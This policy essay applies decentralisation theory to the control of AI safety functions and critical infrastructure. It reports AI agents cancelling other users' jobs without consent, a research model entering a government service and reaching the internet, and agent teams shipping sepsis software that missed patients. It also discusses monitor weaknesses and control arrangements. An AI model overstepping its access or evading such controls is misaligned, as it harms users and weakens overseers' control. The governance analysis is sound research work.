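The economist Wallace Oates's decentralisation theorem (1972) applies when places need different amounts of a public service, its effects stay within each place, and a central government could not provide it more cheaply. Under these conditions, letting each place have its own best level is at least as efficient as giving every place the same level. In *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, Oates (2002) expects a central government to choose uniformity because it has trouble finding out what each place needs, and because political pressure for equal treatment makes it hard to give one place more than another. His rule of thumb is to assign a service to the lowest level of government whose territory includes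 all the service's benefits and costs.

The theorem does not hold when effects spill over into other areas. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, describe a model by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate in which local provision is better when spillovers are weak and central provision is better when they are strong. A simplified version shows how much spillover it takes to outweigh differences in need. Two cities value a unit of protection at 2 and 8, a fraction s of each unit also protects the other city, and providing g units in either city costs g²/2. Cities that ignore their neighbour buy 2 and 8 units, although the efficient amounts are 2 + 8s and 8 + 2s. A centre that considers both cities but must give them the same amount orders 5(1 + s) units for each. Local choice is better when s is below about 34%. If the cities valued protection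 at 4 and 6, the limit would be about 16%, and if they valued it equally, the centre would be at least as good at any s.

By this reasoning, a hospital can choose the AI software for its rota locally, but the decision to publish a model that could help someone make a pathogen should not be made locally, because most of the people at risk would have no say in it.

According to *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007), stronger spillovers can favour local control over central control if local governments would spend more than the central one. Local choice also does not always start a race to the lowest standard. The United States handed some environmental responsibilities to its states in the 1980s, and Oates reports that none of the studies of that episode found a fall in spending on pollution control or in environmental quality. AI companies may compete much harder than American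 states do, so this evidence shows only that such a race is avoidable.

Countries or regions can regulate even a function with global effects before a global authority exists. Blomquist and colleagues point out that nuclear, aviation and food safety rules all began nationally or regionally before they became international.

### Knowledge on the spot

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places. A shipper knows which lorries will travel half empty this week, and a shopkeeper knows which stock is left over. Hayek thought no central planner could collect such facts and act on them in time, so the people who know them must make the decisions.

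In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model how AI could weaken this argument. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a branch of a café chain. Everyone puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning a neighbourhood's tastes. They later divide the proceeds according to how much each adds to the groups they could form. A manager who owns her shop can bargain for more, so she has more reason to make the effort.

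The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs both shops together. Local autonomy, α, is the share of that effort's ordinary value that the manager could realise without headquarters. The part of her incentive that depends on ownership is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the shops and to 1/6 + α/2 if the managers own them, so central ownership motivates the managers more if λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters is always at least as motivated under central ownership as under manager ownership, so total output is also higher under central ownership when this condition holds. If α is 0.2, for example, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by more than 1.6.

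Hayek's objection applies when the manager cannot pass her knowledge on to headquarters. A shop is then useless to headquarters without her, so central ownership weakens her motivation without any gain from coordination. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI removes this obstacle by turning sales patterns, skills and habits into data that headquarters can own. AI also lets headquarters handle more branches at once. If headquarters can handle only K of N branches, the condition becomes λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With ten branches and α at 0.2, λ has to exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can handle five branches, but only 1.24 if it can handle all ten.

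Several of the model's assumptions favour central control. Managers cannot cooperate without headquarters, coordination is equally valuable whichever shops it involves, and knowledge is either fully transferable or not transferable at all. The measure of success is total output, and headquarters never breaks down or abuses its position, so the q of the earlier calculation is zero. Outside the model, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that economic centralisation can concentrate political power. They also expect local people to keep an advantage in rare cases and wherever messages travel too slowly. Their early evidence mostly concerns older information technology. For example, the four largest American retailers' market share rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

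Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI could also make local control feasible in new places by passing on knowledge that only headquarters used to have. Open-weight models are an obvious way to do this, since a rural clinic that runs a medical model on its own computer gains some of the knowledge of a specialist hospital.

A stronger defence of Hayek is that some knowledge does not exist until people do the work. The Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* gives the example of oncologists, who learn how to govern AI in cancer care by using it. The essay borrows from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and water. In eastern Spain, farmers' associations divide the water within each canal, and a tribunal in Valencia settles disputes between communities. Under a similar arrangement, doctors would set the rules for medical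 AI, while a state or a group of states would secure frontier weights. A weakness of the proposal is that a medical body might reject a useful system to protect its members' jobs and incomes.

### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He sorted hazardous systems by two properties. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads quickly from one part to the next, with no slack to absorb it. In a complex system, the parts interact in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators may not be able to see. Tight coupling calls for central direction, because everyone has to respond immediately and as planned beforehand, while complexity calls for local discretion, because the people closest to the trouble have to work out what is going on.

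| | Predictable interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams and railways: central direction | Nuclear and chemical plants: both are needed |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines and post offices: either works | Universities and research firms: local discretion |

In a nuclear plant the two needs conflict. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open while an indicator light suggested that it had closed. The operators followed their training and cut the flow of emergency cooling water, which the reactor needed. Stricter obedience would not have helped, but plant managers can't safely let operators improvise with a reactor either. Perrow concluded that no form of organisation could meet both needs and that serious accidents in such systems were bound to happen eventually. He wanted society to give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

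Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts disagreed. They studied "high-reliability organisations" such as US Navy aircraft carriers and American air traffic control, which run hazardous operations with very few accidents. On a carrier, officers direct routine work, but when the pace rises, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can halt a landing. The organisational theorist Karl Weick explained that such organisations centralise first, using long training to give everyone the same assumptions, so that people can then act separately without waiting for orders. They combine a common standard with a power to stop operations that many people hold.

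Critics doubted that these cases answer Perrow. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan documented near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, whose handlers had looked highly reliable from outside. The engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues argued in 2009 that air traffic control is not tightly coupled, because controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time for recovery. Carrier crews also practise the same operations constantly, while AI developers replace their systems every few months.

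Another reply is layered control, in which each layer has only the authority that suits its speed and knowledge. In a house, a circuit breaker automatically cuts the current in a fraction of a second, an electrician finds the fault later, and a national body revises the wiring code over several years. Power grids use a much larger version of this arrangement. Layering fails if a quick local action harms the rest of the system, as when disconnecting one line overloads neighbouring lines. Designers then have to loosen the coupling between parts by adding slack. For AI, this might mean sending a new model to 1% of customers first, so that a fault doesn't affect everyone at once.

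### One AI agent or one for each user

Experiments with AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, can test some of these ideas. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single coordinator agent serving several users with a team that had a separate agent for each user. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for adding code before a deadline, patients competing for appointments at a full clinic, and friends arranging a group meal or trip. In each scenario, the users wanted more than the shared resource could provide. Paliskara and colleagues tested up to five models and usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario. In some teams, but not all, the agents could exchange messages.

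The coordinator beat the teams with messaging in all four settings. The table gives average results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, both from Anthropic, in that order. For the budget and the code queue, the figure is a percentage of the best possible result. For the clinic, it is how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | One coordinator | One agent per user | Team with the best remedy |
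|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% | Beat the coordinator with 4 or 8 users, but not 16 |
| Code queue | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% | 97%, 97% |
| Clinic | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% | 95%, 92% |

In the group bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's specific request about twice as often as the teams did. With the computing budget, teams without messaging achieved only 7% and 2% of the best possible result. In the clinic, teams without messaging mostly did as well as teams with it, or better, because the agents could read shared notes about the patients.

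Teams failed in different ways. As the budget teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and the Chinese model Qwen cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the user's request, but the message had reached its working memory in only 47–67% of cases.

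The remedies matter more to the case for central control than the original gap does. Adding a lead agent helped with the computing budget, even when that agent could only give advice. In the clinic, the best remedy was a set of common instructions, including a rule against putting off urgent patients. In the group bookings, letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages helped more: the request was honoured in 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% when Paliskara and colleagues reran them unchanged. In some settings, then, a common standard did as well as sole provision or better. But the comparison somewhat favours the teams, because the coordinators in the clinic did not get the extra instructions.

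The experiment gives little evidence about whether a centre is safe. The coordinator saw every request and served all its users faithfully, and nobody attacked it, switched it off or used it against anyone. AI helped to write the scenarios, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check the AI judgements of consent against human ones. The results are still good evidence that separate agents can waste a shared resource even when none of them intends harm.

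### Six questions

Together, this research suggests six questions to ask about any function.

1. Do harms cross borders? If they stay with the people who chose the risk, Oates's theorem favours local control. If they spread, those people will do too little to prevent them.
2. Does the weakest actor decide the outcome? If so, everyone needs to meet a common standard. If efforts add up, funding may be enough, and if the best effort decides, one or a few strong projects can serve everybody.
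3. Can errors be undone? Where they can, a stop power is often sufficient. Where they cannot, someone has to check before the act, which means permission.
4. How fast must action be? When there is no time to consult the centre, local people or machines need authority to act under rules made earlier.
5. Where is the knowledge? Those who have it should make the decisions that depend on it, unless they can pass it on cheaply and in time.
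6. What happens if the centre fails or is abused? The worse the answer, the stronger the case for a weaker form of control, several independent centres or none.

The answers concern different parts of the design, so they cannot simply be added up. Borders, weak actors and irreversible errors affect whether independent choice is good enough. Speed and knowledge affect who should carry out the work, which can stay local even if the rules are central. The danger of a bad centre can outweigh all the other factors, since a function that fails badly without central control may fail even worse under a captured authority.

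### Screening DNA orders

Biologists routinely order DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and mails it to them. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from fragments ordered this way. To prevent misuse, many companies compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The members of an industry group founded in 2009 follow a shared screening protocol and say they have about 80% of the world's capacity, but screening has been largely voluntary. In 2024 the US government published a framework that was to require federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

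The possible harm crosses borders. A company in one country can supply an attacker in another, and a contagious virus could spread from there to everywhere else. The company saves money by not screening, while nearly all the risk falls on other people.

The weakest seller largely decides the outcome too. If five companies screen at levels 9, 8, 8, 7 and 3, an attacker will look for the one at 3. Finding a careless seller may be easy. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies and that 36 had sent them. Even if every company screened at level 9, a customer could buy half of a dangerous sequence from each of two companies, and neither would see the whole. Closing that gap requires comparing orders between companies, which no company can arrange alone.

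Wrongly shipping a dangerous order can do far more harm than wrongly delaying a harmless one. A delay loses a scientist a few days and perhaps some money, whereas shipped material may be impossible to recover, and a released virus is far harder to recall. This favours checking orders before shipping over imposing penalties afterwards. Delivery already takes days, so there is time for a check. Software can clear most orders in moments and leave the doubtful ones for an expert.

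Screening requires both central and local knowledge. Few people can say which sequences are dangerous, and publishing a complete list would help attackers, so a central body is best placed to keep the list. The list also has to keep up with AI. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that they had used AI to redesign known toxins and that screening software missed many of the new versions. They worked with the suppliers on an update, after which the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Each company could have searched for this flaw alone, but one discovery was enough for all of them, so finding flaws is a best-effort job even though screening is a weakest-link one. Knowledge about customers is much more local. A salesperson who has dealt with a laboratory for years can spot an odd order that a distant official would usually miss.

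A single world screening office would be risky. If its computers failed, companies would have to stop selling or sell without checks. Anyone who broke in could steal the list of dangerous sequences and the research plans of every biotechnology firm. A government that controlled the office could delay a rival country's vaccine research and claim it was for safety. Companies can reduce these risks by screening on their own machines or by using encrypted services that compare an order with the list without revealing either. Several bodies could maintain the list, and customers would need a right of appeal.

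The case therefore supports a binding common standard for all sellers, a centrally maintained list, screening by the companies themselves, and the power to stop those that refuse. A single provider would add danger without closing any gap these measures leave. Bostrom's proposal to limit DNA synthesis to a few companies goes further than this evidence requires, as long as most customers still buy from companies. Benchtop machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory could change that. No seller would check each order, so the manufacturer would have to build screening into the machine, and regulators would have to ensure that owners could not remove it.

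## Which AI safety functions should be central?

AI safety includes testing models before release, monitoring them in use, reporting incidents, halting models in an emergency, and researching how to make them safer. As with screening DNA orders, each of these jobs can have a central part and a part that many organisations do separately.

| Function | Central part | Part for many organisations | Main danger of centralising |
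|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | A common standard, with power to block a release | Carrying out the tests | Every tester misses the same fault |
| Monitoring | A common standard for what providers must detect | Watching the models | One body collects everyone's conversations |
| Incident reporting | Shared definitions and a place to send reports | Investigating | Reports reveal weaknesses to rivals |
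| Halting | Stop power | Noticing trouble | A false alarm stops everything |
| Research | Conditions for using the strongest models | The research itself | Unfashionable ideas get no support |

### One standard and several testers

Amodei's proposal to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, makes sense because anyone looking for a dangerous model will use one from the least careful developer. Voluntary testing also puts careful developers at a disadvantage, because competitors who skip it can release sooner.

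A single standard can use different tests for closed and open-weight models. The provider of a closed model can filter requests and ban users, so it is fair to test the model together with those safeguards. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing, so testers have to measure what it can do after a determined attempt to remove its safeguards. If the standard limits how much help an attacker can get, some models would pass as closed services and fail as open releases. The limit would be the same for everyone, although developers of open models might call the result a bias against openness.

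In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), also calls for mandatory national rules with common tests and independent assessors. He would apply the rules only to the few well-resourced laboratories building the most capable systems, and he does not want them to become a policy on open weights under another name. But he also expects open models to steadily approach today's frontier. A smaller developer could use distillation to make a dangerous model cheaply, so a threshold based on what a model can do would catch dangerous models that one based on the developer's resources would miss.

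The main argument against a single test is that any fault it fails to detect will go undetected in every model. Suppose ten models share a dangerous fault and any one test has an 80% chance of revealing it.

| Arrangement | At least one faulty model passes | All ten pass |
|---|---|---|
| All ten take the same test | 20% | 20% |
| Each takes a different, independent test | 89% | About 1 in 10 million |
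| All ten take the same two independent tests | 4% | 4% |

Letting each developer choose its own test therefore works well if the only real danger is that all the models fail together, but poorly if one dangerous model is enough to cause a disaster. Giving every model two tests cuts both risks to 4%, but it also causes more false alarms. If each test wrongly fails 5% of safe models, the two together wrongly fail almost 10%. The second test helps less if the testers share methods and training, because they will then tend to miss the same faults.

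This is a reason to have one standard and several testers. In 2026 the California legislature passed two bills along these lines, and Lehane endorsed them while they awaited the governor's decision. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards.

Having several testers creates a different problem if developers can pick the most lenient one. Economists including Esther Duflo studied this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. A central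 body could similarly assign and pay AI testers without doing all the testing itself.

Governments could also test models themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes strengthening public institutions so that they can evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. A government may have secret knowledge about weapons that private testers lack, but it could fail a model for political reasons, so developers would need a way to appeal.

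More than one standard can apply to the same company. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its safety practices match both California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. Two regulators are less likely than one to miss a problem, but they require more paperwork.

### Who checks the whole system

A model that is safe by itself can behave differently as part of a larger system. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents built on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents worked from 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the software on another 100, including 28 sepsis cases.

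The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of the cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the spending limit.

In each team, a manager divided the work into eight parts, and eight coders each wrote one part without being able to message one another. Srinivasan and colleagues tested five Claude models, usually about 30 times in each arrangement. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

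Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who fail to help because others are present. In the Mythos Preview teams, agents were less likely to run the finished software on real data and less likely to discover that it was missing sick patients. When they did find harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. For all five models, the next table shows each arrangement's gain over the ordinary team in the share of cases caught, and how much of that gain remains after adjusting statistically for whether agents tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it.

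| Arrangement | Gain, in percentage points | Gain after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders. It had to make sure the whole system met the safety goal, and it could change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote for everyone before dividing the work. The lead seems to have worked mainly by getting someone to test and fix the system, whereas the document seems to have made the agents more cautious when writing their own parts. Only using both reliably restored the single agent's level of safety across the models.

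Several other remedies were unreliable, including having agents review each other's work, telling every coder that it was responsible for the system's safety, and requiring coders to report concerns to the manager. Central responsibility was therefore not enough by itself, likely in part because the manager depended on the coders to notice problems and they rarely looked for them.

The second task was to write software that recommended news articles, where avoiding misinformation conflicted with attracting readers. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A regulator that relied on this task alone would have concluded that Mythos Preview's safety suffered least in a team, the opposite of the conclusion from the sepsis task. The lead and the document together again did best, though the Opus 4.6 team remained 8 points below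 the single agent. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap on this task.

In a third set of tests, teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, whose requests ranged from waste management to evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored worse on ethics than a single agent's, but adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' scores above the single agent's.

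All of these agents ran on Claude models, and another Claude model judged their behavior, so the results may not hold for other companies' models. The experiments also studied software teams, not governments or companies. Still, commercial AI products often combine one company's model with tools and data from others, and each supplier may test only its own part. The experiments are a reason to require that someone test the finished product and have the authority to change it.

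### Monitoring

Only the organisation that runs a model can easily watch what it does. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI monitors most uses of its models inside and outside the company, including every internal use that involves tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* suggests that a competitor without such monitoring could save a lot of computing power and use it to cut prices or train models faster. A common standard would remove that advantage, and Lehane wants the law to require developers to monitor for models that act against human intent.

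The standard should specify what monitors have to detect and let providers choose the method. Many monitors read a model's written reasoning, but The Next Web reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said this reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's motives. If the law required this method, every provider's monitoring would have the same weakness.

It would be safer for AI providers to keep their own records of conversations than to send them all to a central body. Providers could share only specific signs of an attack, as computer security companies already do. A central body with all the records could catch some attackers whom no single provider would notice, such as someone who splits a suspicious job among several services. But people discuss their health, legal troubles and politics with AI models, so the central archive would be a prime target for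 spies and would help a repressive government find its critics.

For open-weight models, monitoring falls to whoever runs the copy. OpenAI proposes that governments require developers, hosting companies, businesses that deploy AI and users each to secure the systems they control. A hosting company can monitor its customers' use of an open model much as the provider of a closed model can. When a person runs a model on a private machine, only that person can monitor it.

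### Reporting incidents

Aviation shows the value of a shared reporting system. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

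In 1976 the United States set up a confidential reporting system for the whole aviation industry. NASA runs it, so pilots need not report to the regulator that could punish them. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA removes their names and publishes the lessons. International rules also define accidents and serious incidents, specify which country investigates, and make prevention rather than blame the purpose of the investigation.

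AI companies have much less of this. Lehane supports requiring developers to promptly notify another organisation when a model under development breaks into its protected systems. He also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents, though OpenAI was still working out which incidents that reporting should cover. OpenAI employees can propose incidents for public disclosure, and the company's own Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. OpenAI therefore decides what other developers can learn from its mistakes, even though bad publicity could hurt it.

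The United States and China took a step towards sharing warnings during President Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for incidents, with the next talks planned for November. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence". *Urgent* (2026), an announcement from China's state news agency Xinhua, uses only "artificial intelligence". According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

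US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let each government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents counted or what should happen after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

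So far the channel resembles a Cold War hotline more than aviation reporting. A hotline connects a few officials who need to reach each other within minutes. Aviation reporting collects thousands of minor mistakes from people on the job so that others can avoid repeating them. Airlines also share an interest in safety, because any crash frightens passengers. But an American or Chinese report of an AI incident could show a rival what a model can do and which defences failed, so both governments have reasons to stay silent.

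In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) therefore recommend a modest exchange of technical practice instead of negotiations like those over arms control. They would leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. They would send technical experts along with senior officials, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* emphasizes institutions more. It argues that an agreement between leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can test models, set thresholds and follow up on alerts.

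A channel between two countries also leaves out the rest of the world. In June 2026, during training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. An agreement between the United States and China would not require anyone to tell Australia about such an event.

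### Halting

After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. It described its new arrangements on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A central system called the Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. If the Control Room is disabled or otherwise becomes unavailable, output from the most capable research models also stops.

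The 35 seconds begin only when the instruction arrives. If monitors took ten minutes to detect a problem and staff took five to decide what to do, the model could keep working for more than 15 minutes. OpenAI has automated the response to one urgent case. If a research model reaches the internet, the monitoring system alerts security staff and pauses the work without waiting for them. OpenAI also trains these models without live internet access, and it has teams of its models try to break out, which may reveal weaknesses before an emergency.

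OpenAI also reviews each model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. These reviews are a form of permission within one company. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI wants to base such decisions on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. For a training run, a developer might argue that the model cannot reach the internet, citing the network's design, the results of attempted escapes and the monitors' record of catching them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) continues. OpenAI admits that matching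 the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because models become complex in new ways as they grow more capable. OpenAI also conducts its own reviews, whereas in Britain an outside regulator assesses a nuclear operator's safety case.

A company can stop only its own AI development, not its competitors'. The Next Web reports that days before OpenAI announced a slowdown, Anthropic argued in a risk report that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but a company that stops alone still risks falling behind. Lehane wants governments to agree on shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

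A public authority with the power to halt every company could act on those standards. It could also use that power to punish a company it disliked, and anyone who broke into its systems could shut down AI services nationwide. One safeguard would be to let the authority order an immediate stop that expires after a few days unless a court confirms it.

A developer cannot stop a model from running after releasing its weights, because other people control the machines that run it. The developer could supply software that checks with a central server before each use, but anyone who has the weights could run them with other software. Training the model to stop working after a certain date would not help much either, because whoever runs the model controls what date it sees and can retrain it.

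A halt would therefore depend on every holder's cooperation. If each had a 99% chance of obeying, the chance that all obeyed would be 37% with 100 holders and 0.004% with 1,000. Stopping the largest hosting companies would still be useful if a faulty model were harming ordinary customers, but it would hardly affect an attacker with a private copy. Testing before release matters more for open models, since it is the last time anyone can reliably stop them.

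### Safety research

The case for central direction is weakest for safety research, because nobody knows which methods will work. Independent teams can try different ideas and criticise one another, and one director's mistake cannot mislead them all. Teams with different employers are also less likely to share the same reasons for playing down bad results.

One reply is that independent teams may duplicate each other's work. The earlier figure of 87.5%, for three teams that each have a 50% chance of success, holds only if they fail independently. If there is an even chance that all three are pursuing the same idea, the figure drops to about 69%. Funders should therefore care more about the variety of approaches than about the number of teams.

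Some duplication is useful, though. If a worthless safety method has a 20% chance of passing one team's evaluation, it has only a 0.8% chance of passing three independent ones. Developers may rely heavily on a method that passes, so repeating the evaluations can be worth the money.

The more serious difficulty is access. Outside researchers can study open-weight models freely, but the most capable models may behave differently. *Aligning AI Teams* shows both the value of access and its limits. Its researchers came from Harvard University, the Constellation Institute and Anthropic, with support from an Anthropic fellowship programme. They could test a preview release of Mythos, which had the most striking result on the sepsis task. They published their code, which makes the experiments easier to repeat. But they studied only Anthropic's models, partly because the company's software for running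 agents was easy to use.

Access will matter more as AI does more of the research. Lehane says AI agents can already do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, and that OpenAI aims to build automated researchers to work on safety under human supervision. A company with the best model and the most compute could then run far more safety research than any university. But its thousands of AI researchers would lack the independence of separate teams, because copies of one model are likely to share blind spots and could all overlook the same flaw in their successor.

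Structured access could let outside teams do useful work without giving them the weights. Each additional user makes leaks somewhat more likely, so a central authority would have to set security conditions. If the developers chose the researchers, they could exclude their critics. An independent body could choose the researchers instead, much as the Gujarat experiment stopped factories from choosing their own auditors. It could also guarantee the researchers' right to publish unfavourable results after a short delay for fixing any dangerous flaw.

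## How central should control of AI in critical infrastructure be?

Many organisations jointly run the networks that deliver electricity, water and communications, so one operator's mistake can cut off another's customers. The electricity grid is a good test of how central the control of AI should be, because engineers have spent about a century working out how to divide decisions between local machines and control rooms.

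### The layers of a grid

Generators have to supply as much power as customers use at every moment. If they supply too little, they slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its target of 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe or 60 in North America. A large deviation can damage equipment. Several layers of control respond in turn, starting with the fastest.

Protection relays are the fastest. A relay measures the current and voltage on a line or machine and opens a circuit breaker if the readings look like a fault, such as a tree touching the line. This usually takes about a tenth of a second.

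Automatic frequency response acts next. Each participating generator or battery measures the local frequency and changes its output by −(P/R) × (Δf/f₀), where P is its maximum output, Δf is the deviation from the target f₀, and R is a setting, often 5%. If the frequency drops from 50 to 49.9 hertz, a 500-megawatt (MW) generator with R set to 5% adds 20 MW without any central instruction. In continental Europe this response must be complete within 30 seconds. It stops the fall but does not bring the frequency back to 50 hertz.

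A control centre makes that correction over the next few minutes. It calculates how far its area's exports are above or below the plan, then adds K times the frequency's deviation from its target, where K is the area's usual response in MW per hertz. Suppose an area with a K of 2,000 loses a 500 MW power station and the frequency falls by 0.01 hertz. The area's other generators add 20 MW, so its exports fall by 480 MW and the sum is −480 − 20 = −500. A neighbour with the same K exports 20 MW more than planned, so its sum is 20 − 20 = 0 and its control centre leaves the correction to the area that lost the power station. A single generator could not do this calculation because it has no data on the flows across the areas' borders.

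Dispatch is the slowest layer. From a day to a few minutes ahead, the system operator decides which power stations will run and checks that the grid could survive the loss of any one line or generator.

| Layer | Typical time | Who or what acts | Possible use of AI | Useful central control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relay | 0.1 seconds | Device on the line | Telling a short circuit from a heavy load | Tested settings and fixed limits |
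| Frequency response | Up to 30 seconds | Each generator or battery | Coordinating batteries and car chargers | Common rules for how devices respond |
| Frequency correction | Up to about 5 minutes | Control centre | Predicting imbalances | Direct control, with automatic limits |
| Dispatch | Minutes to a day | System operator | Proposing schedules | Human approval |

A central veto would be too slow for the first two layers. A person who took 30 seconds to approve an action would be about 300 times too slow for a relay and would use up all the time available for frequency response. Software could approve actions faster, but the local device would then depend on a communication link that might fail in the same storm as the power line. The centre can still control these layers in advance by testing the devices and setting limits on what they do.

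AI is already used at some of these levels. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in 2025. According to this guidance, some modern industrial controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. Large language models are used mostly in the business offices of infrastructure companies, and the agencies advise that these models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for physical equipment.

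### Two blackouts

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. A joint US-Canadian task force found that the alarm software of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had failed at 14:14 without its operators noticing. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines sagged into trees. The regional body that should have spotted the danger also lacked a full picture of the grid, because an engineer had repaired its analysis program and forgotten to turn the automatic mode back on.

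Just before 16:06, a relay on a fourth line responded to an overload as if it were a short circuit and disconnected the line. The failure then spread across the region in about seven minutes, shutting down 265 power stations and cutting off 61,800 MW of demand. The task force concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have prevented the cascade. That is about 2.4% of the demand eventually lost, but nobody with the authority to order the cut understood the situation.

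This is a strong argument for central visibility with independent backups. An AI monitor might have detected that FirstEnergy's alarms had gone quiet while neighbouring utilities were phoning to report problems. But if it had relied on the same failed alarm system, it would have missed the problem too. The task force's first recommendation was to make the largely voluntary reliability standards mandatory and enforceable, and the US Congress passed a law to do so in 2005.

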